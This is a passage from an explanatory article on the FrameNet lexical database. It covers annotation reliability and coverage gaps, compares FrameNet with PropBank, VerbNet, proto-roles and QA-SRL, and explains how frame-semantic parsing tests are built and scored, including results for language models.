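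The grant pays for hosting, and new annotation at Berkeley has mostly stopped. Boas and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the project appeared to be "pausing", and that they hoped the pause was temporary. Funding fell after the first two large grants, and trained lexicographers began leaving around 2006 for better-paid jobs at technology companies. The project has looked for cheaper methods. In 2014 Baker reported encouraging results from small crowdsourcing trials with colleagues at Google, and other researchers have since tried using language models as annotators.

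### Would a second annotator agree?

Researchers usually check human labels by having two people annotate the same sentences independently and comparing their answers. Boas and colleagues describe a workflow without this step and report no rate of agreement. The release notes don't report one either, but they describe automated checks, which consist of a set of programs for the annotations and a long list of rules for the frames, frame elements and lexical units.

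Rules can catch an impossible label, such as a Buyer in the Revenge frame, but they are less useful when two labels are both possible. FrameNet's annotators labelled *his* as the Avenger in *Joseph had his revenge on Watney's*. *Snape's* is in the same position in *Snape's revenge on Harry*, but its label is Injured_party. Both labels belong to the frame, so a program that only looked for invalid labels would accept either.

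In one project outside Berkeley, two annotators applied FrameNet's frames to the same text. They picked the same frame-evoking words in 82% of cases, and agreed on the frame in 88% and on the roles in 91%. When they disagreed about the frame, they had usually chosen closely related frames, such as Run_risk and Risky_situation, or one of them had not known that the right frame existed. Most disagreements about roles occurred because one annotator missed a role. If the 88% covers only the words that both annotators picked, they agreed on both the word and its frame about 72% of the time (0.82 × 0.88).

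These percentages suggest that the least reliable step is deciding which words to annotate. Exemplar annotation avoids that step, because the annotator starts with a chosen target, so its labels are probably more reliable than those in the full texts. The percentages are not an error rate for FrameNet, whose staff had more practice and wrote the frame definitions themselves. Without a sample that Berkeley's own annotators labelled twice, it is hard to say what score a well-trained person would get on a FrameNet test, or how close to 100% a model could reasonably come.

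### Missing words and blurred boundaries

FrameNet can include a word but omit its most common meanings. Boas and colleagues discuss a 2005 critique by Patrick Hanks and James Pustejovsky, who found the verb *spoil* in two frames, Rotting (as in spoiled meat) and Desiring (as in *spoiling for a fight*). Together these accounted for less than 3% of the verb's uses in the British National Corpus. The main uses, spoiling an event and spoiling a child, were missing. In 2017 FrameNet also lacked whole frames, such as those for the right triangle that gives *hypotenuse* its meaning and the street with traffic that gives *pedestrian* its meaning, although both were well-known examples of Fillmore's.

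Hanks and Pustejovsky blamed gaps in FrameNet's coverage on the practice of working frame by frame. They argued that editors who fill each frame from their own intuitions will overlook some words, and that no word is finished until every frame is. Boas and colleagues reply that FrameNet aims to cover every sense of every word in the British National Corpus, and that editors can reach that goal either frame by frame or alphabetically. Working on a frame also lets editors compare related words and see which participants each one expresses, whereas an editor working alphabetically would come to *buy* long before *sell*. Boas and colleagues expect to discover the total number of frames by doing the work, and they expect new senses and specialist fields to keep adding to it.

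They also compare the complaint about *spoil* to criticising an unfinished dictionary that has only reached M. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone who finds two senses of *spoil* in FrameNet can't tell that the common ones are missing, whereas a reader of that dictionary knows that S is still to come. While work at Berkeley is paused, nobody there is filling the gaps.

Coverage also depends on the kind of text. Baker warned in 2014 that FrameNet's material was almost all edited prose, so software trained on it would probably do badly on tweets or transcribed conversation. The first full texts were an odd mixture. Of the 17 in Release 1.3, five were *Wall Street Journal* articles, on subjects such as an earthquake in California and bell ringing in English country churches, and the other 12 were reports on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles in countries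 such as Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The editors deliberately left out some vocabulary. Baker thinks technical terms and proper names belong in specialist glossaries and reference works, and annotators seldom choose nouns for plants, animals or manufactured objects as targets. FrameNet also had no way to represent negation. *Never* was in the Frequency frame, along with *seldom*, but nothing marked it as negative. An annotator could therefore label the Buyer and the Goods in *Kim never bought the book* without recording that no purchase took place.

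The boundaries between frames are also inconsistent. Ruppenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria for grouping words used to be informal and intuitive, and the explicit checklist still leaves room for judgement. The editors put *swarm* and *flock* in a separate frame, Mass_motion, because these verbs require a crowd of things moving together. But the editors kept *slither* and *walk* together in Self_motion, although the two verbs apply to very different creatures. Separating verbs by what moves in every case would have produced too many small frames to manage, and the manual warns users that distinctions of this kind may change.

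Osswald and Van Valin found deeper problems in how FrameNet represents causing a change and undergoing one, and in how it treats verbs of cutting and separation. Boas and colleagues accept that FrameNet has inconsistencies. They suggest checking the whole set of frames once FrameNet has covered the core vocabulary of English, but given the pause, that could take a long time. Until then, a model's choice of a neighbouring frame may be a mistake about the word's meaning or a reasonable alternative to where FrameNet draws the boundary.

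### Other languages

Researchers have built FrameNets for more than a dozen other languages. The Japanese project started in July 2002 with money from the education ministry and Keio University, according to StratML, a collection of organisations' plans. There are also projects for Chinese, Korean and French. The Brazilian team's corpus has roughly 104 million words, according to FrameNet's list of related projects, and includes transcribed speech and film subtitles, which the Berkeley project mostly lacks.

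Baker wrote in 2014 that the English frames could be used for most lexical units in each of the languages, but he gave no percentages. FrameNet's website describes a later project to align frames and frame elements across languages and to find out whether some frames are universal and which areas of vocabulary vary most. In 2016, several teams agreed to annotate versions of the same popular talk in their own languages, using release 1.7 as the common standard.

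The evidence so far suggests that many frames carry over to other languages, as one would expect if frames describe situations rather than English grammar. But a team that starts with Berkeley's frames has a practical reason to reuse one that fits tolerably well, so reuse alone is weak evidence that a frame is universal. Languages that share a frame can also differ in the grammar they use to express it. Japanese, for example, rarely makes an instrument the subject of a sentence.

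## How do FrameNet's roles differ from those of PropBank, VerbNet and QA-SRL?

FrameNet is one of several schemes for labelling who did what to whom, and many tests of language models use one of the others. The schemes differ in how many roles they recognise, and some of them do without role names altogether. Two descriptions of the same sale show the differences:

- *Chuck bought a car from Jerry for $1000.*
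- *Jerry sold a car to Chuck for $1000.*

Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005) used this pair in *The Proposition Bank* to compare FrameNet with their own scheme, PropBank, which numbers each verb's arguments. VerbNet, a dictionary of verb classes, uses general thematic roles such as Agent and Recipient. Proto-role annotation replaces role names with ratings of properties, such as whether a participant acted by choice. In question-answer driven semantic role labelling (QA-SRL), annotators write questions about the verb and answer them with phrases from the sentence.

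| Scheme | Chuck | Jerry | The car | The $1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrameNet | Buyer with both verbs | Seller with both verbs | Goods | Money |
| PropBank | Arg0 of *bought*, Arg2 of *sold* | Arg2 of *bought*, Arg0 of *sold* | Arg1 | Arg3 |
| VerbNet | Agent of *bought*, Recipient of *sold* | Source of *bought*, Agent of *sold* | Theme | Asset |
| Proto-roles | Sentient, aware and willing with both verbs | Sentient, aware and willing with both verbs | Changes possession, not sentient | Changes possession, not sentient |
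| QA-SRL | *Who bought something?* / *Who did someone sell something to?* | *Who did someone buy something from?* / *Who sold something?* | *What did someone buy?* / *What did someone sell?* | *How much did someone buy something for?* / *How much did someone sell something for?* |

The FrameNet and PropBank rows follow Palmer and colleagues, except that FrameNet's label for the payment is now Money. The other rows come from applying each scheme's definitions to the pair.

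Only FrameNet's labels directly identify Chuck as the buyer in both sentences. Unlike PropBank's labels, they don't show that the subject of each sentence is the person doing something. FrameNet records this in the links between frames, but a program that compares only the labels on the sentences will miss it.

### Numbers for each verb

PropBank's annotators labelled every verb in about a million words of *Wall Street Journal* text whose grammar the Penn Treebank had already marked. Palmer and colleagues thought a universal set of roles was too hard to define, so they defined roles separately for each broad sense of each verb. For *kick*, Arg0 is the kicker, Arg1 is the thing kicked and Arg2 is the instrument.

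PropBank's Arg0 and Arg1 have roughly the same meaning for every verb. Arg0 is the argument most like an agent, and Arg1 is the one most like a thing affected or moved, so the window is Arg1 in both *John broke the window* and *The window broke*. The higher numbers have no general meaning. Arg2 is an instrument with *kick*, the person who offers something with *accept*, and the distance moved with *edge*, as in *Revenue edged up 3.4%*. PropBank also has tags for times, places, causes and negation that can go with any verb. FrameNet had no tag for negation.

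A specialist took 10 to 15 minutes to define the roles for a typical verb sense. For more than 4,500 senses, that comes to roughly 750 to 1,100 hours before anyone labelled a sentence. Labelling was easier to learn. The annotators ranged from undergraduates to people with doctorates, and most were comfortable with the task within three days.

For PropBank, two people labelled each verb independently, and a specialist settled their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.91 out of 1 on kappa, a statistic that discounts matches expected by chance. That figure covers every phrase in the sentence, including many that are obviously not arguments. On phrases that at least one annotator marked as an argument, the two agreed 84% of the time. They were also correcting the output of a labelling program, which may have made their answers more alike. Even so, PropBank has a published measure of reliability,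 which FrameNet lacks.

The choice of text also affects which uses of a verb annotators see. Of 82 sentences in which *jump* had its most common sense, 79 were about prices or other figures rising sharply. PropBank's annotators later added broadcasts, web text and discussion forums.

### General names

VerbNet extends a 1993 classification by the linguist Beth Levin, who grouped English verbs by the sentence patterns they allow. *Break* and *cut* belong to different classes because English speakers say *The window broke* but not *The bread cut*, and *John cut at the loaf* but not *John broke at the window*. Palmer and colleagues attribute the contrast to the verbs' meanings. *Cut* describes a way of using a sharp tool, which a person can do without success, whereas *break* specifies only the result.

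The verbs in a class share roles from a short list, which had about 20 names in 2005 and 35 in a later revision. Each name is meant to have the same meaning in every class, so a researcher can compare the Agent of *sold* with the Agent of *broke*. The entries also describe what happens in the event. For *Jessica loaded boxes into the wagon*, the entry specifies that the boxes start outside the wagon and end up inside it, and that Jessica causes the change.

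A short list of roles brings back some of the trouble Fillmore had with deep cases, since Chuck is an Agent when he buys but a Recipient when Jerry sells to him. The definitions can also be too strict for real sentences. VerbNet defines an Agent as someone who carries out an event intentionally or consciously. In *Semantic Proto-Roles*, Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues found three newspaper sentences in which the subject of *kill* was labeled an Agent. The subjects were an assassin, an untrained woman who killed a client in a botched job, and an antibody that killed a cell. PropBank labels all three Arg0. In FrameNet's Killing frame, the antibody can be a Cause and the other two Killers.

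VerbNet is a dictionary, not a collection of annotated text. Many sentences with VerbNet labels got them from software that converted PropBank's numbered labels, and people chose the right class when the software found several. This takes less work than labelling from scratch, but any mistake in the PropBank label carries over.

### Properties without names

The linguist David Dowty argued in 1991 that being an agent or a patient (the participant that an event affects) is a matter of degree. *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'* (Levin, 2019) sets out his two lists of properties, one for agents and one for patients.

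| More like an agent | More like a patient |
|---|---|
| Acts by choice | Undergoes a change of state |
| Is sentient or perceives something | Measures the progress of the event, as a lawn does when somebody mows it |
| Causes an event or a change in another participant | Is causally affected by another participant |
| Moves relative to another participant | Stays still relative to another participant |
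| Exists independently of the event | Does not exist independently of the event |

Dowty proposed that the argument with the most agent properties becomes the subject and the one with the most patient properties becomes the object. If two arguments have about the same number of each, either can be the subject. This explains why English has both *buy* and *sell*, since both parties to a sale act knowingly and by choice.

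It also means these properties cannot distinguish a buyer from a seller. Reisinger and colleagues added a question about whether a participant changes possession, but the answer is yes for the car and no for both the buyer and the seller. Levin reports that other linguists have proposed adding properties for having and receiving, which would help distinguish the two.

To apply the theory to real text, Reisinger and colleagues asked how likely each property was on a scale from 1 to 5. All three killers scored 5 for causing the event. The assassin scored 5 for choosing to be involved, the woman 2 and the antibody 1. Answering the questions takes no linguistic training, but each argument has a dozen of them. One annotator spent close to 350 hours rating just over 9,000 arguments, more than two minutes each.

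That annotator's agreement with five others in a pilot study averaged 0.58 on a version of kappa, well below PropBank's figure, although the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The ratings produced about 800 different combinations of properties. Dowty's theory, unlike a short list of roles, predicts such variety. But some of it may be noise, because a single unusual answer to any question creates a new combination. The sample left out negated verbs, verbs with words like *might*, and arguments that are whole clauses.

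### Questions in ordinary English

*Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) presents QA-SRL, a scheme designed for annotators who know no linguistics. The annotator builds each question from a template with slots for a question word, an auxiliary verb, the verb from the sentence and a preposition. *Someone* and *something* stand in for the other participants. The answer must consist of words from the sentence.

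Luheng He and colleagues hired ten freelancers at $10 an hour to label sentences for QA-SRL, and the work cost about 50 cents per verb. The freelancers labelled more than 3,000 sentences within weeks. Their instructions were 5 pages long, compared with 89 for PropBank and 119 for the edition of FrameNet's manual then in use.

On the newspaper sentences, the freelancers' answers covered 86% of PropBank's arguments. They covered 90% of the numbered arguments and 64% of the rest, such as times and manners. Some mismatches were extra information rather than mistakes. For *it was his mother's birthday, so he was going to play her favorite tune*, an annotator asked when someone would play something and answered *his mother's birthday*, a sensible inference that PropBank doesn't record.

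QA-SRL annotators often miss questions they could have asked. When five people worked on the same sentences, one person typically found about 80% of the question-answer pairs that at least two of the five had written. FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues later collected over 250,000 pairs for 64,000 sentences in *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (2018). But when Roit tried to repeat the procedure on new texts in *Crowdsourcing a High-Quality Gold Standard for QA-SRL* (2019), the results were too incomplete to serve as gold labels. Roit therefore selected and trained the workers and then merged their answers, which gives up some of the savings.

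QA-SRL also has no way to connect roles across verbs. Every question must contain the verb from the sentence, so an annotator couldn't ask *Who bought something?* about *Jerry sold a car to Chuck*. A reader who understands the sale can easily answer that question, and it would be a harder test than *Who sold something?*, which repeats the sentence's verb.

### Translating between the schemes

SemLink connects PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet. *Renewing and Revising SemLink*, by Bonial, Stowe and Palmer, describes how it maps a PropBank verb sense to a VerbNet class and that class to a FrameNet frame, with a separate table matching the roles at each step. In *President Bush has approved duty-free treatment*, the president is PropBank's Arg0, VerbNet's Agent and FrameNet's Grantor.

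An early use of the links showed how varied the roles under PropBank's higher-numbered labels are. Researchers divided Arg2 into groups using VerbNet's labels, trained a labelling program on the groups and converted its answers back to Arg2. Its performance on Arg2 rose by 6 points on *Wall Street Journal* text and by 10 points on the Brown Corpus, a collection of more varied writing.

An entry in one resource often links to several entries in another. PropBank has a single sense of *hear*, which corresponds to two VerbNet classes and two FrameNet frames, so someone has to read the sentence to choose between them. Such cases are hard to avoid because VerbNet groups verbs by their grammar, while a single FrameNet frame can contain verbs with quite different sentence patterns.

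The resources also keep changing. When Bonial and colleagues checked the original PropBank-to-VerbNet labels, about a third were wrong or out of date. *SemLink 2* (Stowe, Preciado and colleagues, 2021) later updated the links and nearly doubled the collection to 149,000 labelled verbs. Of these, 99% have a PropBank label, 65% a VerbNet label and 28% a FrameNet label. Before the update, about half had a FrameNet label, but many of the new sentences had no link to a frame. Stowe and colleagues say nobody has yet evaluated the links as a whole.

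A researcher who converted PropBank labels into a FrameNet test would therefore lose most of the sentences. The remaining sentences would probably over-represent verbs with one-to-one links, which are likely to be easier.

### Which labels to score a model against

PropBank is a good choice for testing whether a model can tell the doer (Arg0) from the thing affected (Arg1). It covers every verb in its texts, and its reliability is known. However, a model can get many of the answers right from grammar alone. Excluding passives, Palmer and colleagues found that 79% of subjects were Arg0 and 84% of objects were Arg1. The informative items are therefore passives and sentences like *The window broke*.

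VerbNet is useful for testing whether a model represents general roles, because Agent is supposed to mean the same thing with every verb. The gold labels need checking, though, because a model that doesn't label an antibody as an Agent is following VerbNet's own definition, even if the gold label is Agent. Proto-role questions avoid this problem by asking what is true of each participant. Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025) put these questions to language models in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*.

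QA-SRL has no label scheme, so a model can't fail merely because it has never learned what Arg2 or Side_1 means. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, give this lack of labels as a reason for using QA-SRL with probes. But a high score shows only that the model can match participants to one verb at a time.

Labelling with FrameNet is more demanding than with the other schemes, because a model has to identify the type of situation and then the part each participant plays in it. FrameNet also covers nouns and adjectives, whereas the original PropBank and QA-SRL projects labelled only verbs. Because FrameNet has so many roles, it has few examples of each. Bonial and colleagues count more than 10,000 frame elements, and the whole database has about 200,000 annotation sets. Even if each set labelled three phrases, there would be only about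 60 examples per element on average, while PropBank has over 30,000 examples of Arg0 outside the passive. A wrong answer on a FrameNet test may therefore result from a failure to interpret the sentence, or only from too little exposure to FrameNet's labels.

Pairs like the one about Chuck and Jerry help to separate these explanations. A model that labels Chuck as the Buyer in *Chuck bought a car from Jerry* can clearly apply that label. If it then labels him as the Seller in *Chuck was sold a car by Jerry*, it probably relied on his position as the subject.

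## How does an annotated sentence become a test with a score?

To turn an annotated sentence into a test, researchers hide the annotators' labels, have a model supply its own, and compare the two. The annotators' labels, called gold labels, count as correct. In the full test, the model does three tasks in the order an annotator would: it finds the words that evoke frames, chooses a frame for each, and labels the phrases that express the frame's elements. A program that does this is called a frame-semantic parser.

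*FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) points out that researchers usually test only one of the three tasks and supply the gold answers to the earlier ones. Two papers can therefore both report scores for frame-semantic parsing even though one test was much easier than the other.

### Finding the targets

In target identification, the model gets an unannotated sentence and marks every word or phrase that evokes a frame. *Debugging Frame Semantic Role Labeling* (Kabbach, 2017) lists six targets in a FrameNet sentence about giving to an American charity, *Your contribution to Goodwill will mean more than you may know*. The targets are *contribution*, *to*, *mean*, *more*, *may* and *know*.

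Not all targets are obvious. Das, Chen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Frame-Semantic Parsing* that a preposition evokes a frame only when it expresses time, place or direction. In the Goodwill sentence, *to* seems only to introduce whoever receives the contribution, but the annotators made it a target. A model that skipped it would lose points for a defensible choice. Verbs like *make* in *make a request* look like targets, but the noun evokes the frame. Some targets are several words long, such as *weapon of mass destruction* and *shoot the breeze*.

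Das and colleagues built a parser called SEMAFOR, which found targets by looking up words in a list and then applying handwritten rules. They had first tried a statistical method, but it gave poor results. They did not score this step on FrameNet's release 1.5, because the annotators had not finished labelling some of the test documents. Human annotators also seem to agree least on which words to annotate. These are good reasons for the common practice of giving models the gold targets.

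### Choosing the frame

In frame identification, the model gets a sentence with one target marked and has to name the frame that the target evokes. FrameNet has more than a thousand frames, but its lexicon lists only one or a few for each word. Researchers usually let the model choose only from those, which is called lexicon filtering.

*Do LLMs Encode Frame Semantics?* (Chundru, Poddar et al., 2025) gives the example *In 1994, Pleasant Run served 346 children and 125 families*. *Serve* can evoke Assistance, which is about helping someone, or Capacity, as when a dish serves four. In one version of the test, the model sees a lettered list of candidate frames with their definitions and answers with a letter. The correct answer is the letter for Assistance.

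If the lexicon lists only one frame for a word, the model has nothing to choose. Das and colleagues found that just 50.1% of the targets in their release 1.5 test set had more than one possible frame. They also calculated that a program that always picked a word's most frequent frame would score between 74% and 88%, depending on how it did on words missing from the training data. A score of 90% on all targets may therefore be only slightly better than what a program could get without reading the rest of the sentence. Scores on ambiguous targets are more informative. SEMAFOR chose the right frame for 83% of all targets but only 73% of the ambiguous ones.

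Filtering can also make a question impossible to answer correctly, because the lexicon has gaps and may omit the gold frame. For words it had never seen as targets, SEMAFOR considered all 877 frames in its inventory. The test set had 144 such targets, and SEMAFOR got 23% of them right.

### Finding the arguments

For argument identification, the model normally gets the sentence, the target and the gold frame. It has to find the phrases that express the frame's elements and label each one. When *contribution* is the target, the frame is Giving, and the gold labels are Donor for *Your* and Recipient for *to Goodwill*. Devasier and colleagues put asterisks around the target and ask a language model for the element names and the matching phrases.

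Much of the difficulty is in identifying which of a frame's elements a sentence leaves out. In one set of texts that Das and colleagues used, a frame had 6.7 elements on average, but the sentence expressed only 1.7 of them. A model that fills every element will give many wrong answers.

The model also has to identify where each argument begins and ends. SEMAFOR used a separate program to analyse the sentence's grammar, and considered only single words and complete phrases from that analysis. About 20% of the gold arguments were neither, so SEMAFOR could not find them. A language model that writes out its answer can choose any sequence of words in the sentence.

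### The standard texts

Most recent tests use the full-text annotations in release 1.7, divided as follows. The figures come from Devasier and colleagues.

| Part | Sentences | Frames | Frame elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,353 | 19,391 | 34,219 |
| Test | 1,247 | 6,714 | 11,302 |

These are counts of occurrences, so a frame that appears ten times counts ten times. The test sentences have an average of 5.4 frames each, and each frame has an average of 1.7 labelled elements.

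The division goes back to release 1.5, which had 78 documents with full-text annotation. Das and colleagues used 55 for training and 23 for testing. They first put the documents with unfinished annotation in the test set, since they were not testing target identification and missing targets would not matter there, and then divided the rest at random. FrameNet's staff later added more labels to the same test documents. *Positional Attention-based Frame Identification with BERT* (2019) reports 4,458 frame annotations in release 1.5 and 6,728 in release 1.7, where Devasier and colleagues count slightly fewer. Scores on the two releases are therefore not directly comparable.

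Exemplar annotations are not part of this division, and researchers disagree about whether to train on them. Das and colleagues found that adding exemplars made their parser worse, perhaps because the sentences are unrepresentative and have only one labelled target each. Some later systems benefited from exemplars, including KAF-SPA, a 2023 parser whose F1 rose from 75.1% to 81.3% in the comparison by Devasier and colleagues. That gain is larger than the differences between many competing systems, so a fair comparison has to use the same training sentences.

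### Questions from Yahoo! Answers

Training and test documents in the standard division come from the same collection, which is mostly edited prose. To test parsers on other writing, Hartmann and colleagues created YAGS in 2017 from posts on the question-and-answer site Yahoo! Answers. The posts contain slang and ungrammatical sentences.

Published sizes for YAGS differ. *Positional Attention-based Frame Identification with BERT* reports 1,415 sentences and 3,091 frame annotations. Devasier and colleagues report 2,093 test sentences, 364 frames and 4,162 frame elements. The 364 is probably the number of different frames, but that would not explain the difference in the number of sentences. The two groups may have used different versions of the data.

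YAGS also tests FrameNet's coverage. Chundru and colleagues note that some of its targets have no entry in release 1.5, while others have a gold frame that the lexicon does not list for that word. A parser restricted to the listed frames would always get the second kind wrong. Chundru and colleagues collected figures showing that Hartmann and colleagues' frame identification system got 87.6% right on release 1.5 but only 62.5% on YAGS. *Robust Semantic Parsing with Adversarial Learning for Domain Generalization* (2019) reports that Hartmann and colleagues concluded that choosing the frame was the main obstacle to parsing unfamiliar kinds of text.

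Devasier and colleagues found that many argument labels in YAGS are not defined in FrameNet. A model that follows FrameNet's list of elements cannot produce those labels, so a low score on YAGS is only partly evidence that the model struggles with informal English.

### Scoring one answer

For frame identification with gold targets, the score is usually accuracy, the percentage of targets for which the model chose the right frame. Argument identification is scored on precision and recall because the model can give too many answers or too few. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the gold labels that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

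Suppose a model labels the arguments of *contribution* in the Goodwill sentence like this:

| Frame element | Gold label | Model's answer | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | *Your* | *Your* | Yes |
| Recipient | *to Goodwill* | *Goodwill* | No |
| Theme (the thing given) | None | *contribution* | No |

One of the three answers is right, so precision is 1/3. The model found one of the two gold labels, so recall is 1/2. F1 is therefore 0.4, although the model correctly identified who gave to whom.

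Leaving out *to* counts as two errors, because *Goodwill* is scored as a wrong answer and *to Goodwill* as a missed one. The model would have scored higher if it had not labeled a Recipient at all, with a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.5. Whether the label should include *to* depends more on FrameNet's conventions than on meaning. When *to* is the target in the same sentence, the annotators label only *Goodwill*, as the Landmark.

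Kabbach shows a real parser making the same kind of mistake on *The college's 1000 students were forced to take shelter in the gymnasium*. For the target *forced*, the gold Effect was *to take shelter in the gymnasium*, and the parser left out the first *to*. For *shelter*, it labelled the students as the Protection and the gymnasium as the Danger. Neither answer received any credit, although the first mistake hardly affects the meaning of the sentence and the second reverses it.

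Researchers normally score a test set by adding up the right, wrong and missed answers from all the sentences and calculating F1 once. Every argument then counts equally, whatever its frame, so a model can score well by doing well on the common frames. The standard scoring also uses only one label per phrase. In *We ousted the mayor*, annotators label *the mayor* as both the person and the job, but the scoring counts the second label as an error if a model gives it.

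### Credit for being close

The best-known rules for more lenient scoring come from SemEval-2007, a competition for language-processing systems. *SemEval'07 Task 19* (Baker, Ellsworth and Erk, 2007) describes its frame-semantic task, which used a travel guide's introduction to Dublin and two texts about weapons programmes. While annotating these texts, FrameNet's staff created almost 40 new frames. No parser could have output the new frames' names, so the organisers gave partial credit for choosing a related frame. The credit fell by 20% for each link between the parser's frame and the right one.

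By this rule, a parser that chooses Getting for *buy* earns 80% of the credit, because Commerce_buy is a kind of Getting. That seems fair, since the parser has missed only the payment. The frame for *sell* is two links away, so a parser that chooses it still earns about 60%, even though the two verbs describe the sale from opposite sides.

Partial credit can make weak results look acceptable. When Das and colleagues ran SEMAFOR on the competition texts, 210 of the 1,059 targets were words missing from its list. It chose exactly the right frame for only four of them but received some credit for 190. Across all targets, partial credit raised its score for frame identification from 60% to 74%.

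The organisers also scored the answers by a second method, which required only that a phrase contain the main word of the gold phrase. If *Goodwill* counts as the main word of *to Goodwill*, the model in the worked example gets two of its three answers right and finds both gold labels, which raises its F1 from 0.4 to 0.8. The competitors gained much less. Of the six pairs of scores that Baker and colleagues published, three went up under the second method and three went down, although they wrote that the systems did rather consistently better under it.

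The competition's gold annotations included null instantiations, but the scoring ignored them, and as far as the organisers knew, no competitor tried to identify them. Devasier and colleagues also score only phrases that are present.

### How the conventions developed

Daniel Gildea and Daniel Jurafsky began the automatic labelling of FrameNet's roles in 2002. Their program used exemplar sentences and was given the frame in advance. According to Kabbach, it was good at finding Agents but bad at finding Manner and Location. Kabbach praises the detail of their error analysis and complains that few later researchers did anything similar.

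SemEval-2007 made the task more realistic by giving competitors unseen texts with no frames or targets marked. Three groups submitted results, but only two attempted the arguments. The best parser, LTH, had an F1 of 42% for frames and arguments together. Its team had the test data for longer than the rules allowed, so its lead is not entirely reliable. SEMAFOR later reached 46% on the same texts, and Das and colleagues then set the split between training and test documents that researchers still use.

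The competition's scoring program awarded points for correct frames as well as correct arguments, so once researchers started supplying gold frames, parsers got points for information they had been given. In the gymnasium example, these points raise F1 from 0.50 to 0.70. Kshirsagar and colleagues corrected this in 2015 with a version of the program that can leave frames out of the score. Swayamdipta, Thomson and colleagues used the corrected version to compare their parser, Open-SESAME, with older ones in *Frame-Semantic Parsing with Softmax-Margin Segmental RNNs and a Syntactic Scaffold* (2017).

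The following scores are all for the release 1.5 test set, and are now of historical interest only.

| Parser | Gold answers supplied | What earns points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMAFOR | Targets | Frames and arguments | 64.1% |
| SEMAFOR | Targets and frames | Frames and arguments | 79.9% |
| SEMAFOR | Targets and frames | Arguments only | 59.1% |
| Open-SESAME, basic version | Targets and frames | Arguments only | 62.9% |
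| Open-SESAME, best version | Targets and frames | Arguments only | 68.9% |

SEMAFOR's score ranges from 59% to 80%, depending on the input it is given and how its output is scored. That range is about twice the ten-point difference between SEMAFOR and the best version of Open-SESAME, a neural network. The basic version of Open-SESAME outperformed SEMAFOR without any grammatical analysis, and adding such analysis improved it further. The best version also combined five copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point.

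How the data is prepared can also affect the score. Kabbach found that replacing the programs that split up and analyse the sentences could improve argument identification by about as much as recent parsers had. Kabbach, Ribeyre and Herbelot later showed in *Butterfly Effects in Frame Semantic Parsing* that small changes of this kind could alter which parser scored highest.

Researchers built the next generation of parsers by fine-tuning BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and similar models on FrameNet. One system, FIDO, compared the target in its sentence with the definitions of the candidate frames and lexical units. Chundru and colleagues put the same definitions in their prompts. Other parsers represented a sentence together with the frame's list of elements and predicted where each element's phrase started and ended.

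By 2023 the best of these systems identified about 93% of frames correctly on release 1.7, and 85% for ambiguous targets. Progress on arguments was slower, and the best F1 with gold frames was about 75% for systems trained only on the full texts. Devasier and colleagues used these scores as the baseline for evaluating large language models.

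## Can language models tell which frame a word evokes?

General-purpose language models usually choose the same frame as FrameNet's annotators, even without training on FrameNet. Chundru and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. For each target, the prompt gave the sentence and the frames that FrameNet lists for the word, and the model answered with the letter of a frame. With five worked examples in the prompt, it chose the right frame for 83.5% of the targets in FrameNet release 1.7. Fine-tuning on the 19,391 targets in the training texts raised its accuracy to 91.9%.

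The best earlier system, COFFTEA, had reached 92.6%. *Coarse-to-Fine Dual Encoders are Better Frame Identification Learners* (An, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was built from two copies of BERT. One copy turns the target and its sentence into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each frame's definition, and COFFTEA picks the frame whose numbers are most similar to the target's. It was trained first on unrelated frames, then on frames that the same word can evoke. Llama is far larger than BERT, but its extra size brought no advantage on this test once both had been trained on FrameNet's sentences.

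### How much choosing the test involves

About half of these answers require no choice, because FrameNet lists only one frame for the word. Devasier, Gurjar and Li (2024), in *Robust Frame-Semantic Models with Lexical Unit Trees and Negative Samples*, calculated that a target in the full texts has 2.12 candidate frames on average, so the ambiguous targets must average a little over three. Random guessing would get at least 30% of those right, and at least 65% of the whole test.

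The ambiguous targets give a better idea of what each system can do.

| System | All targets | Ambiguous targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five examples in the prompt | 83.5% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 91.9% | About 84% |
| FIDO | 92.1% | 83.8% |
| COFFTEA | 92.6% | 85.0% |

The 84% is an estimate. Fine-tuned Llama made 538 mistakes on 6,714 targets. It could choose only from the lettered options it was given, so nearly all the mistakes must have been on the half of the targets with more than one candidate.

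Without fine-tuning, Llama does much better than chance on ambiguous words but gets three in ten wrong. Its overall score of 83.5% is within the range that Das and colleagues calculated, on FrameNet release 1.5, for a program that always picks a word's most frequent frame. But that program needs labelled text to learn the frequencies, while Llama had only five examples.

The words around the target also reveal a lot about its frame. An and colleagues replaced each target with a blank but still gave COFFTEA the list of candidate frames. It chose correctly 85.8% of the time, which works out to about 71% of the ambiguous targets, slightly more than Llama got right with the word visible. The list also helps. With the target visible, COFFTEA's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 87.3% when it had to choose from all of FrameNet's frames.

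Prompted models can score higher when the frames are few and distinct. In *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing*, Garat, Moncecchi and Wonsever (2025) asked six models to find the targets as well as the frames, but only for six frames about violence, such as Killing and Robbery. The best model, DeepSeek Chat, had an F1 of 94.3%, and all six were above 90%. The only 100 test sentences were all exemplars for those frames, so a model rarely had to choose between similar frames or decide that a sentence contained no violence. Some of the counted mistakes were also due to incomplete annotations in FrameNet. One sentence describes people who *tried to assassinate her; and killed off two of her closest political friends*. FrameNet's exemplar labels only *assassinate*, so a model lost points if it also correctly marked *killed*.

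### What a frame's name gives away

Chundru and colleagues varied how much information they gave Llama about each candidate frame. A frame's definition describes the whole situation, while a lexical unit's definition is a short gloss of the word's meaning in that frame, such as "perform duties or services for someone" for *serve* in the Assistance frame.

| Information about each candidate | No examples | Five examples |
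|---|---|---|
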